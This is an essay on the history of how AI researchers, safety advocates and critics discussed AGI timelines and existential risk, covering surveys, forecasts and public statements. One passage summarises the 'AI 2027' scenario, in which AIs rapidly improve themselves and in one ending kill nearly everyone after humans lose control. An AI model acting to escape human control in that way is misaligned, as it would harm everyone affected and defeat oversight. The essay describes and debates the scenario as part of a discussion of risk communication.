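In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute, studied 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. In more than a third, the forecaster expected it 15 to 25 years after making the prediction. The predictions that had already failed looked much like the new ones. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

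Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were indistinguishable from non-experts'. In 2016 Katja Grace traced this to a spreadsheet mistake, and they agreed with her. They had read a column as recording each forecaster's expertise, when it recorded how the forecaster had reached the prediction. Their finding that predictions clustered about twenty years ahead did not depend on that column.

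In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom offered an explanation for the clustering. He called two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change", close enough to hold people's attention and far enough away to allow for a series of breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. He added that forecasters may have only about twenty years left in their careers, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong.

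Anyone who had read this work knew that a twenty-year forecast would sound like all the others and would probably be no better supported. That was reason enough not to give a date, even for someone with no reputation to protect.

### What the surveys asked and found

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller also surveyed four groups, including attendees at a conference on AGI and the hundred most cited authors in AI. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Bostrom wrote that these medians put too little probability on later dates.

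The sample was easy to criticize because it included AGI enthusiasts and only 29 of the hundred top authors had replied. In 2016 Etzioni ran his own poll, asking AAAI fellows when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 80 answered. Two thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni described both groups as placing it beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that the experts were not worried. But someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it would also have had to choose "more than 25 years".

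The 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger cited was larger. Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. They gave some respondents a probability and asked for a year, and gave others a year and asked for a probability. Combining the answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. They asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds like almost the same event, but with this wording the even chance came at 122 years, 77 years later.

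They also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later tried to grade the forecasts. The median respondent expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023, and to decipher an unknown language from something like the Rosetta Stone by 2036. Asterisk's writer found it "hard and subjective" to say exactly when AI had first reached any of these milestones, even though they are much better defined than human-level intelligence.

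The surveys gave safety advocates a respectable way to mention dates without making their own forecasts. Advocates could report that AI researchers thought AGI plausible within decades. The wide disagreement among respondents also supported the advocates' premise that nobody knew when AGI would arrive.

### Capability caution

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. At least 90 percent of the participants approved each of the 23 principles they adopted. In one, headed "Capability Caution", they wrote that there was no consensus and that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

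Four months earlier, the AI100 panel had written that superhuman robots were probably not possible. The Asilomar principle rules out that kind of confidence without claiming that anyone will build such a machine, and it contains no date. LeCun and Russell both signed it. The signatories also agreed that people should plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI in proportion to their expected impact. The 2015 letter did not contain the word "risk". The Asilomar list thus combined modesty about capabilities and dates with much blunter language about the stakes, and the modesty may have made that language easier to sign.

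### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In his October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky argued that even people who were unsure when AGI would arrive should not wait until it looked closer to work on safety. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported it. When two other people in the room, secretly working for the experimenters, ignored the smoke, only a tenth of students did. Yudkowsky concluded that the main use of a fire alarm is to let everyone know they can leave without looking foolish, and he thought there would be no such signal for AGI.

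Even the people closest to an invention may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium very unlikely three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky's examples show that such surprises are possible, but he selected inventors who were too pessimistic. Simon and Minsky, who were also close to their subject, were too optimistic.

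Yudkowsky had better evidence from a conference panel whose members had confidently said that AGI was decades off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, sounding much less certain than before. One named high scores on the Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Within months researchers had made an unexpectedly large advance on the test, though not to the level the panellist had named. Yudkowsky thought that neither the people who called AGI distant nor those who called it near were using a model of how the field progresses.

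He did not say in the essay that AGI was close, but he made agnosticism sound much less comfortable than Russell did, because someone who doesn't know the date also doesn't know that it isn't soon. He also attributed the general silence to fear of embarrassment. His explanation doesn't depend on AI winters, since the students in the smoky room had no history of failed predictions to be embarrassed about.

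### What it cost to name a date

Someone at a World Economic Forum meeting asked Russell when superintelligent AI might arrive. As Dihal retells the story from Russell's book, Russell guessed that it might come within his children's lifetime, and stressed that the meeting's rules made this "strictly off the record". Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article that cited his remarks and carried pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

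Russell's estimate was very vague and no bolder than the survey medians, yet it still produced the kind of coverage that Amodei was later pleased to avoid. Russell had evidently expected trouble, since he insisted on the rules. But the trouble came from a newspaper that wanted a frightening story. No colleague accused him of repeating the mistakes of the 1960s, and nobody's funding was at stake.

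Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in a 2019 comment on the forum LessWrong that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype. She said many worried that the field would lose credibility and funding if the bubble burst, especially those who had lived through the AI winters. They regarded long timelines as "appropriately skeptical and more scientifically respectable". She linked to statements by Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Rodney Brooks as examples of prominent researchers saying that AGI was far away.

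This is the most direct link anyone in the period drew between the AI winters and talk about dates. Krakovna wrote it at the time, and she worked among the people she was describing. But she was describing mainstream researchers and did not say that she or other safety researchers had adjusted their words to suit them. The mainstream researchers may also simply have believed what they said. Another commenter, who worked on practical uses of deep learning, thought professionals were trying to manage the hype cycle because they expected a crash in public opinion to cost legitimate research its funding.

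### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Krakovna was replying to "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019), a post by former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that made the opposite charge. Taylor argued that the pressure was to predict short timelines, because a project attracts more money if people think it can succeed soon. She cited the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros, and by 2013 many people considered it a failure. Taylor also cited Japan's Fifth Generation project. Some American scientists had privately admitted that colleagues exaggerated the Japanese threat to get government money, and she saw something similar in claims that safety-minded people must build AGI before others did.

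She meant motivated reasoning, in which people come to believe whatever suits them, and didn't think most people were consciously lying. She also thought the field sustained the short timelines by telling critics like Gary Marcus to offer an alternative or keep quiet.

Scott Alexander objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a "lie" or a "scam". He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked for non-profits, and many of those Taylor was criticising were professors. He also thought that somebody could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been a better test than trading examples. Taylor replied that an essay may reasonably describe one bias without describing its opposite.

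Another commenter pointed out that a researcher could get most of the benefit of both positions by saying that AGI was very far away but narrow AI would be profoundly important, which would attract money without requiring anyone to think about the dangers. Several people added that LeCun, one of the critics Taylor quoted, could hardly be part of a short-timelines scam when he kept telling the public that "we're very far from building truly intelligent machines".

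Taylor also reported a reason for silence unrelated to money or respectability. A well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, arguing that getting people to think them through might bring AGI sooner. Some commenters defended this silence, although one noted that a person could still publish their probabilities and say how much of their reasoning they were withholding. So at least some of the reticence about dates was a deliberate attempt to avoid helping anyone build AGI.

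Six years later, one participant in the discussion returned to say that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been "straightforwardly directionally correct in 2019". This seriously weakens the essay's conclusion, since the people Taylor thought deluded were closer to the truth than the sceptics. It doesn't refute her claim about incentives, because people can be right for bad reasons. But if researchers who feared another AI winter were leaning towards long timelines, as Krakovna said, that made their forecasts less accurate.

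### Cotra's report

Open Philanthropy had already moved some way from agnosticism about dates. In 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that there was at least a 10 percent chance within twenty years of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term let him discuss dates without defining AGI. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation probably held most of the money in AI safety, so it cared a great deal about getting its decisions right. A funder choosing between 5-year and 25-year projects can't be as agnostic about dates as someone writing an open letter. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, for a report on likely dates. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, explains in its introduction that anyone who wants to shape powerful AI needs to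 know when it might appear.

Alexander explains Cotra's method in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system using several comparisons with biology, including the computing power of a human brain and all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. She took a weighted average of these "anchors". Then she estimated how fast the computation available for training would grow, given falling prices, rising spending and better algorithms, and worked out when it would reach the amount required.

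Moravec and Waltz had made similar extrapolations decades earlier, but Cotra replaced their single line with a range of possibilities. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her results:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Even chance by | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra (2020) released her work in the post *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked readers not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by putting the main graphs on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's official view and that the draft might contain errors. She did not mention hype, but a graph without its caveats could easily have been misreported, as Russell's remark was. One reader of the post compared her framework to a climate model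 and thought it far better than polling "people with vaguely related credentials".

In 2021, her colleague Tom Davidson tried to quantify agnosticism about when AGI would arrive. He asked what someone should expect if they knew little more than that people had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and hadn't succeeded. He estimated about an 8 percent chance by 2036, which is low but not negligible.

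#### Why the forecast was too late

By early 2026 Cotra's date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to Alexander. Drawing on a later comparison with real data, he mainly blames her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200 percent. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she had effective computation growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold. The gap she was trying to measure was about twelve factors of ten, which would take almost 22 years to cross at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

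Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for a transformative system. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical and treats the amount of computation AGI requires as the hard thing to estimate.

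A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suggested that pressure to seem respectable might have more or less settled Cotra's date in advance, so that if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date reasonable. The commenter meant motivated thinking, not deceit. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median estimate from 2050 to about 2040 and attributed the change mostly to thinking and talking to people rather than to events. The commenter found it suspicious that her estimate had moved in the same direction as the general mood.

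Alexander answered that he believed this less after looking into it, because she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress to use. The commenter replied that most of her 2022 changes were to other parts of the model, so she'd had other ways to reach an earlier date. The commenter also conceded that she made the revision before the release of ChatGPT, and so before the biggest change in public mood.

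## Plainer warnings and the charge that they are hype, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, OpenAI warned journalists about AI, and many researchers decided the warning was advertising. The next year, Cotra asked her readers not to post her graphs on Twitter.

### A precaution that looked like marketing

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a *language model*, or program trained to predict the next word of a text. It had learned from 8 million web pages and could often continue a short opening with a page or more of coherent prose. It scored 70.7 percent on the Winograd schemas, the pronoun test that had come up on Yudkowsky's panel, beating the previous record of 63.7 percent. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam.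 It instead released a version about 8 percent of the size.

Dario Amodei was one of the seven people who wrote the announcement, and their approach was similar to that of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They listed specific harms from a system that already existed. They admitted its faults, such as writing about fires burning under water, and said they were not sure they had made the right decision. They did not mention extinction or AGI. If modest, practical language prevents accusations of hype, it should have done so here.

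According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt that stirred up fear and hype. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academic language researchers, who thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. EFF, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had shown the model to a few journalists first, which led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF asked for public education instead of "existential fear-mongering about vague threats". OpenAI's own list of threats was neither existential nor especially vague, so the complaint about fear-mongering fits the headlines better than the announcement.

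In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane argues that OpenAI had departed from an informal public relations strategy in which most AI researchers played down the pace of progress in public. Researchers were happy to tell people to distrust current AI because it fails in unexpected ways, but it was much more controversial to say that fast progress was itself a source of risk. A doctoral student at Cambridge told Shevlane that there were two conversations about the future of AI, a quiet one among researchers and another for the public.

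Shevlane traces this habit partly to the AI winters. Researchers feared that if they excited the public and progress then disappointed, they would face a backlash and lose funding. One compared overstating AI's abilities to "taking on credit card debt" that the industry would have to repay. Another warned in 2020 that people would stop taking researchers seriously if they raised the spectre of AGI after every breakthrough. Because both were explaining their own dislike of big claims, their remarks are some of the better evidence that the winters indirectly made researchers cautious. But neither mentions a winter in the passages Shevlane quotes, and the second was not writing about GPT-2, so the connection is partly Shevlane's own inference.

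Critics also had reasons for suspicion unrelated to the 1980s. In 2019, OpenAI was moving away from being a non-profit and raising capital. One researcher thought OpenAI had made the right decision about the model but explained it to the wrong audience. VentureBeat reported a discussion in which Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia called the approach counterproductive, while Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said they had been cautious because they weren't confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones.

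OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By August a recent Brown University graduate had built a copy. All this makes the original alarm look excessive, but researchers at Cornell found that readers believed GPT-2's news stories nearly as often as real ones from the *New York Times*.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave a reason for delaying GPT-2's release that applied even if the model was not dangerous. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he said that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and OpenAI was creating one. Such practice is best done before the danger is serious, but the public took the delay as a warning about GPT-2 itself.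 Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a language model in stages, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". He had responded to the 2016 paper in much the same way.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

Shevlane's student described a public silence but didn't say how many people were keeping quiet or what they thought. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. If researchers had been hiding a common worry from each other, most would have held it but guessed that few of their colleagues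 did.

Michael and colleagues (2023), in the published version, compare the answers with the average guesses:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
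| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Funding and jobs in NLP will fall by at least half within 10 years | 30% | 38% |
| Funding and jobs in NLP will fall by at least half within 30 years | 62% | 51% |

Researchers were divided about AGI, and they judged the extent of that division almost correctly. They were just as accurate about catastrophe, which more than a third of them thought plausible. So by 2022, at least, a typical NLP researcher who worried about AGI did not think they were alone.

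The gap on revolutionary change is larger, at 16 points, but I would not conclude from it that researchers discussed the largest effects of AI less than they thought about them, because respondents tended to guess too near the middle. When 89 percent said their field had been good for the world, the average guess was 73 percent, which is also a gap of 16 points.

Researchers who guess their colleagues' views accurately may still stay silent. Someone who knows that four colleagues in ten think AGI is a distraction has a good reason to avoid the subject in front of them. The survey also came too late to show what researchers believed in 2012 or 2016. The 327 people whose answers Michael and colleagues report were about 5 percent of those eligible. More than half lived in the United States, and many had heard about the survey on Twitter.

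People outside the field may have been the most likely to misjudge its views. One of the survey's organisers summarised the results for a forum of AI safety enthusiasts in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, and a reader replied that they had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic. This is only one reader's reaction, but a safety advocate who made the same mistake would have softened a message that many NLP researchers were ready to hear.

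Some of the answers support careful wording. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought revolutionary change plausible but did not think AGI should be a priority, so a speaker who avoided the term "AGI" could still have reached them. Some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and said they would have agreed with milder wording. Michael and colleagues advised against treating either view of AGI as obvious when addressing the whole field.

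Some respondents still feared another AI winter. Thirty percent expected NLP funding and jobs to collapse within ten years, though only 7 percent agreed without qualification.

### Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement

Within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, some of the most respected people in the field were giving warnings they would once have considered eccentric. In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton left Google. He had once thought Shane Legg "pretty crazy" for predicting human-level AI by 2028, and had himself expected AI smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more. He now guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

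Hinton said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. The restraint he had felt was an employee's ordinary restraint about his employer, and he did not mention hype or the AI winters. He changed his estimate because of what the new models could do. This matches Selman's account of the earlier change of mood, in which researchers were persuaded by progress in AI, not by better presentation.

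On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, by then at Anthropic. The organisers said people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted to overcome this obstacle and to show signatories how many others agreed with them.

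The 2015 letter had also won broad support by saying very little, but it mentioned harm only as "potential pitfalls". The 2023 sentence is almost entirely about danger. It still gives no date and does not use the words "general intelligence" or "superintelligence", so a person who expected AGI in 2100 could sign it. Researchers could therefore always have been plain about the stakes while staying cautious about dates and vocabulary, as Critch and Krueger had already shown in their 2020 report.

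### The case for candour

MIRI went much further in May 2024, when it announced a communications strategy to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI hoped to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas that can get a hearing in politics.

MIRI's communications manager had often been advised to be more diplomatic and to save credibility rather than use it up "on being weird". MIRI rejected the advice for three reasons. Many other groups were already being pragmatic, and according to MIRI many of their staff agreed with it in private but gave a "watered-down version of the message" in public. MIRI also believed that audiences could tell when somebody was managing them. Finally, it wanted measures so drastic that nobody would adopt them without hearing the full reason. It accepted that people might stop inviting it to things, and it asked those who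 had "largely kept silent" about the risk to start discussing it with friends and family.

MIRI had an interest in describing its rivals as timid, and it didn't name any of them. But its staff had long known many of these people, and its account resembles what Goertzel found among AGI researchers in 2006.

In June 2025, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the fullest argument for candour in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025). He urged people to state the danger they actually believed in without embarrassment, because listeners notice shame and take it as a sign that the belief is shameful. He had no objection to politeness. But he called it cowardly to think superintelligence will probably kill everyone and instead tell a senator that AI might help terrorists make biological weapons, even if the remark about terrorists is true.

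Soares thought this kind of substitution did harm in several ways. It uses up meeting time, and it can confuse people who are trying to understand the problem or turn possible allies into opponents over a side issue. It makes the speaker less believable the following year, when they return to say that the real danger was something else. Listeners can also sense that something is wrong. His example was SB 1047, a Californian bill that, in his summary, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Soares asked why anyone who believed that everybody was going to die would propose annual reports. He thought politicians had drawn the natural conclusion that the bill was ordinary regulation of a promising industry, and had opposed it as such.

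A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares admitted that the episode fitted both views equally well.

As new evidence, he reported that he and Yudkowsky had asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. He also described a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests' boldest warning was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might begin to wipe people out in as little as three years.

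Soares suspected that people expected to feel uncomfortable saying something far from the consensus, and mistook this for a sign that it would go badly. One reader who recommended the post admitted they had been more guarded than they now wished, partly because others had so often advised caution. This is first-hand testimony that safety advocates passed caution on to one another, whatever outside sceptics thought.

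Soares was open about how he had chosen his evidence. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and so did most people who work in AI. These refusals matter because early safety researchers had chosen their words mainly for AI researchers, whose response he could not report. Praise from generals and economists in 2025 is little evidence of whether a blunter paper would have found co-authors at Google in 2016. His friend similarly said that courage working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023.

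### The case for restraint

Several people who shared much of Soares's concern disagreed with him in the replies. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought people should state their worries plainly but not treat them as obvious when the listener finds them strange. A listener who hears a disputed claim presented as obvious may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue, and will find it harder to ask why anyone should believe it. He had made this mistake himself in a talk. He preferred to say openly that some claims (for example, that AI will matter enormously) are easier to accept than others (for example, that an AI might want to take our things).

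Another objection, from one critic, was that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. If so, those who had waited lost little, since the same warnings would have failed earlier. Soares replied that staffers had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and that blunt people had done much to change minds. AI improved and people spoke bluntly over the same years, and an account of private meetings can't separate the two effects.

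Some people also hedged because they were unsure. A commenter who put the risk at about 25 percent thought that many ways of stopping AI would make the world much worse, so for him a qualified statement was the candid one. He compared a bare demand to stop with Iranian leftists' campaign against the Shah, which succeeded but brought in a government they had not wanted. Soares, however, thought many such people were confident that the race to build superintelligence was reckless, and that they let their real uncertainty about numbers hide that confidence.

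Critics also doubted that a stronger SB 1047 could have passed. Soares partly agreed, recalling that he had said at the time that his version would be less likely to become law but better for public debate, though he warned that this might be hindsight. So the disagreement was partly about goals, since restraint makes much more sense for someone who wants a modest bill this year than for someone who thinks modest bills are useless.

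### The charge that warnings serve the companies

Other critics thought the field had too much bold talk. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, published a longer version of their argument in 2025.

The charge of hype begins with how AI companies raise money. They say that AGI is close, and investors pay for the chips and data centres that will supposedly produce it. Because the favoured method is to use ever more data and computing power, this investment strengthens the few firms that already control both. None of this requires a clear definition of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft defined it in their agreement by $100 billion in profits.

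AI Now then argues that a goal so vague and grand overrides every other consideration. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, defended the climate costs of data centres by saying that people won't coordinate to solve climate change and AI has a better chance. Officials can put off dealing with the harm present systems do by saying that something much bigger is coming. The goal also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses know what happens when a hospital adopts an AI tool, and parents know what facial recognition does in a classroom, but in a debate about AGI the experts are the people who build it.

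On this view, warnings of extinction have the same effect as the sales talk. They present unreliable products as all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China, and reduce policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. AI Now wrote that those most vocal about existential risk had "done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anybody. It also used the history of AI hype, which had once made safety researchers cautious, as an argument against them. In the 1980s the American government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing programme, partly from fear of Japan, and the programme failed by its own standards.

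Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, are harsher. In their book *The AI Con* (2025) they argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for many unrelated kinds of automation. In their view, people who promise paradise and people who predict doom share the assumption that programs which predict text are on the way to becoming minds. When the extinction statement appeared in 2023, they answered in *Scientific American* with a list of harms that had already happened, including wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

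Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone has a commercial motive. In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign them around it. They expect people and institutions to slow AI's spread in the same way and to keep control throughout. In "AGI Is Not a Milestone" they add that a company's announcement of AGI would give governments and businesses no particular reason to act, because AI can have an ability in the laboratory before that ability affects the world. They also worry that if governments kept powerful AI in a few trusted hands, they would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to cope with misuse.

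#### Replies

The usual reply to the charge of hype is the one Katja Grace gave, that people were worrying about AI risk in 2009, long before there were AI companies with valuations to inflate. MIRI and Hinton were not promoting those companies either, since MIRI wants governments to shut down the companies' main line of work and Hinton left a well-paid job at one of them.

This refutes the cruder accusation that executives invented the danger, but not AI Now's claim that the warnings have this effect "coincidentally", whatever the intent behind them. The history even helps the critics here, because people who took the danger seriously started several of the companies that are now racing. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. They then set out to build it. Legg had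 both hopes and fears about AGI when he co-founded DeepMind.

But a claim can be convenient for a company and also true. Whether AI might kill people depends on what AI systems can do and whether anyone can control them, not on who profits from the warning. At some point the critics have to argue that the systems are weak.

Later results have weakened that part of their case. AI Now mocked "Humanity's Last Exam", a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, as a grandiosely named test of narrow abilities. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025, they reported a best score of 8 percent. Anthropic reported 74.2 percent with tools in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). AI Now also endorsed the view that AI can only compress and remix what people have already made. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a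 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). The agents had no existing proof to remix, though people dispute the credit for the method.

AI Now's strongest statistic came from a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But they were judging only current approaches, and a new one could be just as dangerous. The political argument doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. Even if a company built a machine that proves theorems, it could still use the promise of AGI to avoid regulation, and nurses would still know more about hospitals than its engineers.

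### "AI 2027" and the cost of a date

"AI 2027" came out in April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and took the opposite view. It is a month-by-month story by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, Scott Alexander and three others. An imaginary American company builds an AI that outperforms its best programmers in early 2027. The company sets many copies to work on AI research, each generation speeds up the next, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and the AIs kill nearly everyone by about 2030. In the other, people slow down in time to keep control.

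The story put dates on Good's intelligence explosion. It abandoned all three of the old credibility strategies, and it attracted attention. Soares notes that Vice President J. D. Vance had read it shortly before an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI were getting out of control. Vance said that he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on.

The date in the title of AI 2027 was earlier than the one its authors thought most likely. According to 80,000 Hours, they expected the superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than it appears in the story. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2028 when the story came out, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Part of the change came from correcting the model. Each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find, and accounting for this properly made their dates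 one to two years later.

The whole industry was moving the same way. In January 2025 Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, after the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Laboratories trained them on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier jobs, but it mostly didn't. Models that excelled at logic still couldn't reliably book a flight. More than two thirds of the improvement also turned out to come from giving models longer to think, which is expensive to keep increasing. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year.

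MIT Technology Review's "The AI doomers feel undeterred" (December 2025) described how safety advocates responded after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Most of those interviewed had not changed their minds about the danger, but they were frustrated that others took the disappointment as a reason to relax. Some worried that overconfident dates would lead people to dismiss their warnings, a problem Russell and Cotra had been careful to avoid. If 2027 passed quietly, a reader who remembered only the title of "AI 2027" would conclude that its authors had been wrong, although they had never thought 2027 more likely than not.

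The disappointment lasted only a few months. In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released major new models on the same day, and both companies said the models had helped to build themselves. In January, 80,000 Hours had explained why people had stopped expecting AGI soon. A few weeks later it added an update because they had started expecting it again. It thought opinion had swung too far both ways while the technology had improved fairly steadily. It also cited a study of forecasts made at the start of 2025, mostly by people who expected fast progress. On average, they were right about AI's scores on tests of ability but underestimated revenue, predicting $16 billion a year for three leading companies when the actual figure was about $30 billion.

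As of December 2026, "AI 2027" can't be fully judged, because the superhuman programmer it predicts is not due for a few months. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but research is harder for it. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", Epoch AI (October 2026) let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. In November, Epoch AI reported in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task taken from its work. These results suggest that the story's timetable for research is too fast, though the systems tested are far more capable than any that the sceptics of 2016 thought worth discussing.

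The two camps were closer than their titles suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in *Asterisk* with several "AI 2027" authors. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that the effects of strong AGI would not be normal at all if it were built soon. They still disagreed about how likely it was to be built soon.

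### "Super Intelligence" becomes an official term

The 2015 letter avoided the word "superintelligence", but on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. "What's In A Name?", by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), explains that the executive order tells agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" without changing the legal definition. The new term therefore applies to everything the old one did, including a program that sorts benefit claims.

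The order uses Bostrom's word for AI in general, so it is not a victory for his side. The term no longer distinguishes the machine he feared from other AI, such as a spam filter, and anyone who wants to warn an official about that machine will need another word. The administration adopted the term as a compliment to the technology, after safety researchers had avoided it for years because it sounded like hype.

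Amodei's language has changed as much as anyone's. In 2016 he wanted researchers to limit themselves "for now" to the kinds of systems people were actually building. On 30 November 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

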